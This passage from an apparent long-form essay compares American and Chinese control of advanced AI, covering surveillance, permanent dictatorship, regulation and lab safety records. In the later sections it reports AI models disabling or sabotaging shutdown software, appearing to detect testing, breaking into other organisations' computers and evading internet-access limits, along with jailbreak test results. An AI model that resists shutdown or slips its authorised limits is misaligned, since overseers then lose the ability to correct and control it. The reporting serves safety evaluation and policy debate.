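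One lab's departure might change Chinese thinking very little, since OpenAI and Google would still be in California, and the chip controls and Trump's speeches would continue. Beijing's view of a lab may also depend less on its location than on its military contracts and whether its chief executive talks about defeating China. A lab that worried about provoking a race could change those things without moving. If it thought the race would continue whatever it did, it would have little reason to leave to avoid provoking one, and the comparison of risks would then depend on which country's victory is more dangerous.

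## Surveillance and permanent repression under American or Chinese control

Many people who want the United States to reach superintelligence before China fear a permanent dictatorship. This fear favours locating an AI lab in the United States only if AI can make a dictatorship permanent and the Chinese government is more likely than the American one to use it that way.

### How totalitarian governments have ended

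In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked how long a totalitarian government could last. Totalitarian governments, such as Stalin's and Mao's, try to remake human nature and control almost everything people do. Caplan thought China after Mao had become merely authoritarian.

The main totalitarian governments did not last long, but Caplan thinks they could have. Only a crushing military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were secure even while millions of their people starved. Reform came later, when conditions were better, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming. Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew until the Soviet Union collapsed.

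Caplan thinks new leaders changed course mainly because richer and happier countries existed next door. Senior officials were the most likely to see those countries for themselves, and they lost faith in their own system. A government could cut itself off, as North Korea did, but it would learn little from abroad and might fall so far behind that its enemies could overthrow it at little risk.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make such a government last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet public afraid. Secret sceptics inside the party brought the system down, and street cameras would not have found them. In 2008 he imagined that a future government might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep sceptics out, or extend its leader's life so that it never needed a successor.

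An autocrat could use a language model to search everything an official had written over twenty years for signs of doubt. Replacing officials with AI would also shrink the coalition of supporters that Egorov and Sonin (2024) consider the key to an autocrat's survival.

| What has ended or softened such governments | How AI could weaken it | What could still go wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| A new leader with different aims | The old leader could leave his instructions to AI systems that outlive him | Somebody may still be able to retrain the AI |
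| Officials and soldiers who lose faith | AI could look for signs of doubt in their messages, or replace them | The software may miss sceptics, including the engineers who run it |
| Richer, freer countries abroad | AI could filter foreign news and make discoveries that a closed country once had to copy | A rival with better AI could still overtake it |

A ruler has to deal with all three of these dangers, because any one of them can end his government. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. The government then has about a 5% chance of lasting a century. If AI removes two of the dangers, that chance rises to about 37%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is still only about 1 in 23,000. The 1% figure is invented, but the example shows that a dictatorship can become much more durable without becoming permanent.

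### Locking in values and institutions

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in their 2022 report *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* that AGI could remove the remaining dangers too. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps much longer.

Human institutions drift from their founders' goals because each generation interprets those goals a little differently. Computers can copy information exactly and correct errors in it, so the founders could store their goals, or a whole AI system that understood them, in many places. The institution could regularly compare the copies and replace any that had changed. If something unforeseen happened, it could start up an unaltered early copy of the AI system and ask what it would do. AI workers and police would not grow old or gradually come to sympathise with the public. If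 the institution was also much stronger than every rival, no outsider could bring it down.

The argument assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. If they can't, a dictator who hands his government to AI may lock in goals that nobody chose. The same methods could also preserve a constitution that protected minorities and free speech, though they would preserve its mistakes too. A country that expected its moral views to improve would want to lock in as little as possible, perhaps only a rule against anyone else locking in more.

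Caplan considers a totalitarian world government the worst case. Its officials would have no foreign country to envy or foreign army to fear, and they could let science stagnate without falling behind. In 2008, on the economics site Econlib, he estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, is more reassuring. It argues that a government would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, which would take several unlikely steps.

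A decisive advantage in AI would give whichever country had it a shortcut to the first of those steps. If an American victory ended all foreign competition, it would also remove the foreign examples that might embarrass a later American dictator. Caplan's argument therefore gives as much reason to worry about how complete a victory is as about which country wins.

### What China does with AI

The best statistical evidence on AI and repression comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether local governments there buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology reduces unrest.

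Researchers used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with nearly three million government contracts by prefecture, a unit of local government. About 28,000 of the contracts were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies. One of these contracts, signed in Heilongjiang Province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

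They then looked at how each prefecture's purchases changed after unrest, allowing for nationwide trends. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 incidents), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (roughly 0.7 contracts). The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and whether other places had unrest the same day. This gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. That range is probably too high, because the calculation includes a random step and the median estimate from their 100 runs was 0.24.

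The technology also seems to have helped suppress unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose security agencies already had more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Security agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, so they had begun, on a small scale, to need fewer of the people who might refuse an order.

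The companies also gained. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten (49%) more software products than expected. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression may therefore help pay for better AI, which makes repression easier.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The contracts they studied do not state a motive, so they infer from a purchase's timing that it was political. Their evidence also concerns local protests, which, if Caplan is right, do not bring down totalitarian governments. It does not show whether AI can identify a disloyal minister or guarantee a loyal successor. The contracts end in 2019, before chatbots could read and summarise millions of private messages.

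The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank founded by the Australian government, covered newer systems in *The Party's AI* (December 2025). The report describes Chinese companies using language models to find and remove political posts, while human censors still handle difficult cases. It also describes AI in police cameras, in software that helps prosecutors and judges, and in prisons that monitor inmates automatically. The Chinese government is also supporting language models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which would help it monitor conversations that few Han Chinese officials can read.

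That report is better evidence of what the Chinese state wants than of what it can do. Companies that sell surveillance systems have good reason to exaggerate, and an official document that announces a "smart" court may describe little more than software for drafting paperwork. The institute also did not measure whether AI had led to more arrests or harsher sentences. The way the stages connect is still worrying, because a mistaken match by a police camera could pass from one automated system to the next without anyone having both the time and the courage to question it.

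### What the United States does with AI

American law also leaves a lot of room for AI-assisted surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But federal agencies buy location data that brokers collect from phone apps, and the agencies argue that *Carpenter* does not cover these purchases. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for them, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to senators that the bureau buys commercial data.

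As Amodei argued in the Pentagon dispute, AI makes this gap in the law more serious because it could infer from such records where millions of people worship, whom they meet and which protests they attend.

The government also gets data about Americans through Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The agencies collect many messages between these foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search them. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched the data for information about 133 people arrested during protests over the killing of George Floyd, and about more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress has since tightened the rules, but in April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for most searches for information about Americans failed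 in the House on a 212–212 tie.

The US government's most aggressive documented uses of AI are in immigration enforcement. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help it choose people to deport and track their departure. ICE officers also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces. According to government documents obtained by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government may keep the photograph for 15 years, even for citizens. In January 2026 the same site described another Palantir tool that shows officers a map of possible targets and scores how likely each person is to live at the listed address.

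The US government has also targeted political speech. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Many of the students' American classmates had expressed similar opinions about Gaza, but the government could not deport them.

In September 2025, federal judge William Young ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. No Chinese court would rule against Xi's government in a comparable case. American reporters had also published the details of the surveillance, and members of Congress had questioned officials about it. These are large differences between the two countries, but a ruling months after an arrest does little to protect a student who has already left the country or learned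 to keep quiet.

### How democratic are the two countries?

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden rates nearly every country on how democratic it is. Its 2026 report, which covers 2025, put China in the lowest of four categories, closed autocracy. The report moved the United States from the top category, liberal democracy, to the second, electoral democracy, for the first time in half a century.

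V-Dem asks several experts on each country to score things such as whether elections are fair and whether the government obeys the courts. A statistical model adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, and V-Dem combines the results into indices from 0 to 1. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature strong enough to restrain the government, and laws that protect individual rights.

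The model cannot correct a mistake that most of the experts share. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that expert ratings showed a worldwide decline in democracy, while measures that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little of it. The experts might have become more pessimistic because news coverage had. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern leaders often weaken democracy while still holding elections, so simple measures miss much of the damage.

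Academics who dislike Trump may well have exaggerated the American decline, but bias is unlikely to explain the gap between the United States and China, where voters cannot remove the ruling party. However, the ratings do not measure how either country would behave after AI had replaced most of its officials. If AI locks in a country's institutions, their condition at that moment will matter much more than their average condition over the previous fifty years.

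### Whose AGI would be worse?

In 2025, someone who was neither American nor Chinese asked on LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* The best answers in favour of the United States were about its institutions. One participant argued that the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in China, citing the suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Another replied that leading labs publish little wherever they are. American voters, judges and journalists could also obstruct anyone who tried to use an early AGI to seize power.

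Elections are perhaps the best reason to prefer the United States. One participant expected AGI to change ordinary people's economic position so much that American politics would also change quickly. The country would have a few chances to change course before anyone locked in the long-term future, while China might have none. This argument is better than the claim that American leaders are kinder, because it doesn't depend on those leaders being good. It is much weaker if AGI arrives and becomes decisive within a single presidential term.

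Other participants doubted, as Katzke and Futerman do, that these institutions could restrain whoever controlled a superintelligence. One wrote that earlier administrations, even with overwhelming power, might have kept behaving democratically out of bureaucratic habit, but that the present one was already trying to erode the limits on what it could do.

Some defended China on economic grounds. AGI may make most workers unnecessary, and one participant thought the Communist Party would share the proceeds more equally than American billionaires would. He considered this at least a hundred times more important than free speech. The reply was that Xi has campaigned against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and during recessions has preferred investing in industry to giving households money. Citizens who cannot work, vote or strike would depend on the party's willingness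 to keep sharing.

National culture is a poor reason to prefer control by either country. One participant cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which used surveys from 87 countries to test whether Asians are less attached than Westerners to values such as personal autonomy and free expression. Japan scored above the United States and Britain, and the difference between Asia and the West disappeared after Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge. Taiwan shares much of the mainland's cultural heritage and is a democracy. If Chinese control would be worse, the likely reason is the Communist Party's monopoly on power.

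### When a ruler no longer needs the public

Most of this evidence is about governments that still have something to fear from their people. An Australian essayist, trying to estimate how good a future led by the Communist Party would be, suggests that the party might loosen its control once its rule was secure. If everyone knew that rebellion was impossible, the government could let people say almost anything and use small drones to stop the few who turned to violence. The essayist tentatively expects most people in such a future to live fairly well, perhaps with more personal freedom than Chinese people have today.

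Governments repress people partly because they fear them, but that fear is also one reason they build hospitals, raise wages and back down after protests. China abandoned its harsh COVID lockdowns soon after demonstrations in several cities in late 2022, though the demonstrations were probably not the only reason. A government with nothing to fear from its people would have less reason either to repress them or to help them. Its treatment of them would depend much more on what its leaders wanted for its own sake.

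A government's present conduct is only a rough guide to how it would behave once its power was secure. The mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang suggests that Chinese leaders want cultural uniformity as well as order, since preventing violence doesn't require forcing people to give up their language and religion. A party that wanted uniformity could pursue it more thoroughly once nobody could resist. The essayist adds that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed much once secure, and that free speech is worth less if it cannot change anything. The Soviet Union did relax after Stalin, but under new leaders, and a ruler with AI might never need a successor.

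American conduct is even harder to predict, because no American leader has been free of courts and elections. Presidents have mostly obeyed judges, but that is weak evidence of what a president would do if no judge could stop him. The surveillance of foreign students is a discouraging example, because the government used its new tools first on people with few legal defences. If AI weakened everyone else's defences, citizens might be in a similar position.

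The American advantage is therefore largest before anyone becomes too strong to challenge. Until then, the United States is much more likely than China to expose an abuse, stop it in court or vote out the person responsible. After that, the comparison depends on the characters of the few people in power, who are not yet known. The essayist still prefers an American lead, mainly because a society that tolerates disagreement is more likely to keep making moral progress. On this view, a Chinese-led future might be pleasant enough but still far worse than what people could have achieved. This argument also depends on American society remaining open after it wins.

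### For people who are neither American nor Chinese

American institutions protect Americans much better than they protect anyone else. Foreigners cannot vote in US presidential elections, and the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, does not cover the search of a foreigner's home abroad. Section 702 is designed to collect foreigners' messages. Even the restriction that Anthropic fought the Pentagon to keep forbids only the mass surveillance of Americans. V-Dem's ratings measure how a government treats its own people, so they are of limited use for judging how it would treat foreigners.

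Some of the LessWrong participants still thought foreigners would do better under the United States, because it has immigrants from almost everywhere, many of whom care about what happens in the countries their families came from. One argued that Washington had treated its allies fairly well in the early Cold War, when it was far stronger than they were, and would probably do so again, but admitted that this had seemed obvious a year earlier and no longer did. Another suspected that the United States would be the more dangerous winner in one respect, because it would be more likely than China to form a world government. This participant argued that Americans tend to regard their values as right for everybody, while a Chinese government might be content to let foreigners live by values it considered worse.

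China has interfered beyond the mainland, including in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Its companies also sell surveillance systems to foreign governments. Beraja and colleagues list a Huawei "Safe City" project in Laos as one example, but they also list German and Israeli companies, so a repressive government's surveillance equipment could come from either side in the race.

The answer depends a good deal on where a person lives. People in Taiwan have an obvious reason to fear a Chinese victory most. American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, so Venezuelans may see less difference between a Chinese victory and an American one. For most people outside the United States, the gap between C and U is probably smaller than it is for Americans, because they have less at stake in whether American democracy survives.

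People in other countries also have a strong interest in neither country winning completely. Caplan points out that the more independent countries there are, the greater the chance that one of them will become freer and make the rest look bad. A Canadian or a Kenyan might reasonably prefer a modest American lead to a Chinese one, and still be alarmed by an American lead so large that no other country could refuse the US government's requests.

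## Which country is likelier to restrain a dangerous AI system

The Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power might make it quicker than Washington to switch off an AI that had begun to act against human wishes. But someone would first have to notice the danger and be able to tell the people who could order a shutdown.

### A party that wants brakes

Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at UC San Diego, made this case for Beijing in a May 2025 interview with Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. He said party leaders fear that somebody, abroad or within the party, will use powerful AI to take power from them. As evidence, he cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he considers responsible for AI. According to Shih, Ding said China should not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are.

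Shih expects the Chinese Communist Party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with orders to stop it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. His argument doesn't depend on Chinese officials caring about humanity, because a party that refuses to share power with voters is unlikely to want to share it with an AI.

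However, the controls Shih describes are mainly for censorship. When Patel asked what would make DeepSeek's team shut an AI down, Shih's example was one producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. A misaligned AI could avoid forbidden subjects for years, giving the team no reason to act. The party also wants the technology. Shih expects it to spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek find chips, and he says winning the technological competition with the United States matters to Xi personally.

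The party's attachment to power can also lead to bad decisions. According to Shih, its leaders will accept slower growth, and even deaths, rather than give up control over banks or let scientists become more independent. But independent scientists are among the people most likely to find a hidden fault in an AI. Shih also says nearly everyone in the groups that now make policy ranks below Xi, and nobody would dare contradict him. Xi could probably stop every lab in China very quickly if he believed a system was dangerous, but hardly anyone could persuade him that it was.

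### Who would find out?

One-party states have a poor record of listening to bad news. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness, and the government did not confirm until 20 January that the illness spread between people. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident of 1986 only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Soviet engineers had discovered three years earlier that the reactor's emergency shutdown could briefly increase its power. Nobody fixed the fault, which contributed to the explosion. An emergency switch at DeepSeek would be of little use if employees were afraid to report that it did not work.

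American companies hide faults too. Boeing employees misled regulators about software on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. China had less to lose because the plane was American, but this is still a case of its government acting first. American institutions did better afterwards, when prosecutors, Congress and reporters revealed what Boeing had known.

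Many outsiders watch American AI labs. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asked for the Chinese equivalents of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and of several similar groups. He also asked whether anyone at a Chinese lab had resigned over safety, as several people at OpenAI have. Another participant cited a 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, as evidence that Chinese experts discuss AI safety and sometimes human extinction, though less prominently than Americans do.

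In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used the same public service as any customer. It warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

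The Straits Times calls this kind of public assessment unusual in China. The assessment shows that Chinese researchers can criticise one of the country's best-known companies, at least over a product on public sale. They might not be able to if the government had declared the system vital to national security. American researchers would also struggle to study a secret system, but an American employee who saw a danger could at least warn people outside the lab and the government, while a Chinese employee would have to report it to superiors and hope they listened.

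### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law on catastrophic risk from AI. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which these companies could easily afford.

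New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version is closer to California's law, which gives the state information about a dangerous model but no power to block its release. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) groups with the other two. Congress has passed no binding equivalent.

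The federal government has held models back without a dedicated law. Its directive on two of Anthropic's models lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model. The public release followed on 9 July. These cases show that Washington can act quickly. But in Anthropic's case the government was worried that the models were good at hacking, and it is hard to know whether it would act as fast against a model that had started to disobey its makers.

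Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. An accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks that companies must test for. Most concern content, such as threats to "socialist core values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules apply only to models offered to the Chinese public, so a lab could develop a dangerous system and use it internally without registering it.

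| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes, including loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yes |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register | Hardly |
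| China's labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Protect users of AI companions | No |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Voluntary, published in September 2025 | Guidance on managing risks | Yes, including loss of control |

China's rules on human-like AI deal more with emotional dependence than with catastrophe. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over a conversation if the user threatened suicide. An amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but does not specify how developers should prevent a loss of control. Only the voluntary framework discusses loss of control at any length, along with AI that helps people make biological,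 chemical or nuclear weapons.

China has strong powers over AI companies, though it designed them mostly for other problems. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous chatbot could still refuse to register it or order the company to suspend it. But officials who test mainly for forbidden content are less likely to discover that a model is dangerous. California does ask developers about such dangers, but largely trusts them to respond.

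### What safety rules cost in a race

American opponents of AI safety laws argue that the laws would help China catch up. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that they would raise training costs by 1–2%. He started with two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, putting METR's budget at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research's at $15 million, and assumed that a big company might spend $25 million on similar work. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity mattered more than the direct cost, and suggested 1%. The rest of his estimate covers later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

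Alexander then compared this with the American advantage in computing power, which he put at ten to one. If training became 2% more expensive, the advantage would fall to about 9.8 to one. Selling China large numbers of advanced chips could reduce it to roughly two to one, according to figures he took from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He found it odd that some people who call safety laws a gift to China also support those sales.

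Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that safety rules would slow AI labs by more than their direct cost suggests. Facebook's legal department makes up about 2.5% of its staff (2,000 of 80,000 people), but Krishnan thinks it slows the company by far more than that. He expects safety staff to have a similar effect because engineers would have to wait for them. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008, and doubts that China will always be content to follow rather than lead. He would still accept some rules, including tests before release and protection for whistleblowers.

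Krishnan's point about delay is convincing, but he does not estimate how long the delay would be. Rules that slowed American labs by 1% would set them back less than four days a year. A 10% slowdown would set them back about five weeks a year, a noticeable part of a lead over China of four to eight months. The delay would also grow each year the rules stayed in force. Five weeks could be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself, but that is also when a safety test would be most valuable.

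Some rules may even protect the American lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 makes large developers explain how they secure unreleased model weights. If that requirement leads one lab to prevent a theft, the law could save the United States far more time than complying with it takes.

### Comparing the labs

Seven independent experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute in June 2026. They used evidence, mostly from public documents, on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

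| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | C− | F |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | F | F |
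| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The five American companies average 1.78 overall and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one point, while Anthropic and xAI are two points apart. Anyone who trusts these grades should therefore care at least as much about which American lab leads as about whether the leader is American.

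The index gives credit for disclosure, which accounts for some of the American advantage. It scores companies on whether they answered the institute's survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the five that did. It also scores them on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral told AFP that the index does not suit companies that publish their model weights, an objection that the three Chinese companies could also make. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta and xAI on current harms, the area that depends most on how models perform.

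The institute tried to allow for these differences by giving the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and one reviewer, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. Reviewers for the previous edition, *2025年冬季全球AI安全指数报告* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), praised several practices that Chinese law requires. But the 2026 edition criticises Chinese companies for "complete passivity" in leaving long-term safety entirely to the government. If the government is looking mainly for forbidden content, there may be no one watching for a loss of control.

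The US government's tests are more direct but more open to suspicion. In September 2025 CAISI, the government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI tried to "jailbreak" the models by wording harmful requests so that they would ignore their safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests and the American models with 8%, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. One DeepSeek model was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions from a third party.

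CAISI ran this evaluation under Trump's plan for winning the AI race, and its report calls Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. When CAISI later claimed that Chinese models were falling further behind, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. Political bias could affect which tests CAISI chooses and how it describes the results, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 94% to 8%.

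In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and a US institute tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The UK's involvement makes this finding harder to dismiss as American propaganda. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. It was therefore less capable than the American models, but more willing to help than the versions customers can use. The scores compare only capability, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

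These tests mostly show how easily a person can misuse a model, so they provide little evidence about which country's models are more likely to escape human control. Fangcun's shutdown test is more relevant, but American models have failed similar ones. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even when testers had told it to allow it. The two groups used different tests, so their results do not show which country's models are safer.

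### Do American labs use their lead to slow down?

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise in version 3.0 of its published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

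This condition has some logic, since a lab that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the typical lead at the frontier has lasted about seven weeks, so Anthropic may rarely be far enough ahead to meet it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, which the index's reviewers called "moving the goalposts". In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that no company promised to go first.

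Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks while preparing its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Six days after restarting, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" on its own scale for hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended outside hacking tests and its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

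On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate the speed of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

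OpenAI paused again in late September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. This broader pause covered training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could use external tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

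These pauses are the best evidence so far that American labs will give up time and money for safety. Shelving a finished product is expensive, and no law required it. But the labs paused in response to failures that had already happened, and they decided when to restart. The first pause lasted only two weeks, about an eighth of a four-month lead over China. Z.ai, which had no lead, delayed GLM-5.3 for at least as long. None of the pauses shows what a lab would do if it had to stop for six months while a competitor caught up.

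### Would either government press the button?

The opening post of *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* predicts that a government will eventually have to shut down popular and profitable AI projects, and would not bet on the United States to "hit the big red button". Trump gave that doubt some support in late September 2026, when he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", almost the opposite of what Ding said at Davos. But neither statement reliably predicts what either government would do in an emergency. The Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models even though it opposes regulation, and no Chinese leader has yet had to shut down a domestic system that seemed to be winning the race.

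A rough calculation shows how the two countries' strengths might combine. Suppose Americans have an 80% chance of noticing that a system is dangerous, a 70% chance of being able to stop it if they notice, and a 30% chance of deciding to do so if they can. The overall chance of stopping it is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 17%.

If China's chances are 40%, 95% and 50%, its overall chance is 19%. These figures are guesses, and small changes can reverse the ranking. Raising the American chance of deciding to stop from 30% to 50% would raise the overall American chance from about 17% to 28%, above China's.

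The American weakness in this example is easier to fix than the Chinese one. An election, a new law or a frightening accident could make Washington more willing to act. The Communist Party could become much better at noticing danger only if it tolerated scientists and employees who contradict it in public. A participant in the same discussion adds that most people who campaign on AI risk have more influence over American labs and politicians than over Chinese ones, which is a reason to want the leading lab to be somewhere they can influence it.

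Openness in the United States could also help China stop a dangerous system of its own. If an American researcher found and published that a common training method produced models that hid their intentions, Chinese officials could read the result the same day and check their own models. The Chinese government might treat the same finding as a state secret if a Chinese lab made it first.

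## Whether a lab could leave, and what another home would change

The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 led several European politicians to court the company, though most asked for something smaller than a new headquarters.

### The invitations of 2026

Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Amodei in early March, within days of the Pentagon's formal designation. He called London "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation" and offered to help Anthropic "expand operations further" there, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. Despite the headline, Khan does not ask the company to leave San Francisco in any of the passages the article quotes.

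The British government had more concrete plans in April. Officials proposed a bigger London office and a dual listing, which would let investors trade Anthropic's shares in both London and the United States, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The prime minister's office supported the plans, and officials meant to present them to Amodei when he visited in late May. Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain at the time.

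The June directive showed Europeans how easily they could lose access to American models. Anthropic switched off the two models for everyone outside the United States because it could not sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, according to *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of an exemption even for Britain, a close ally.

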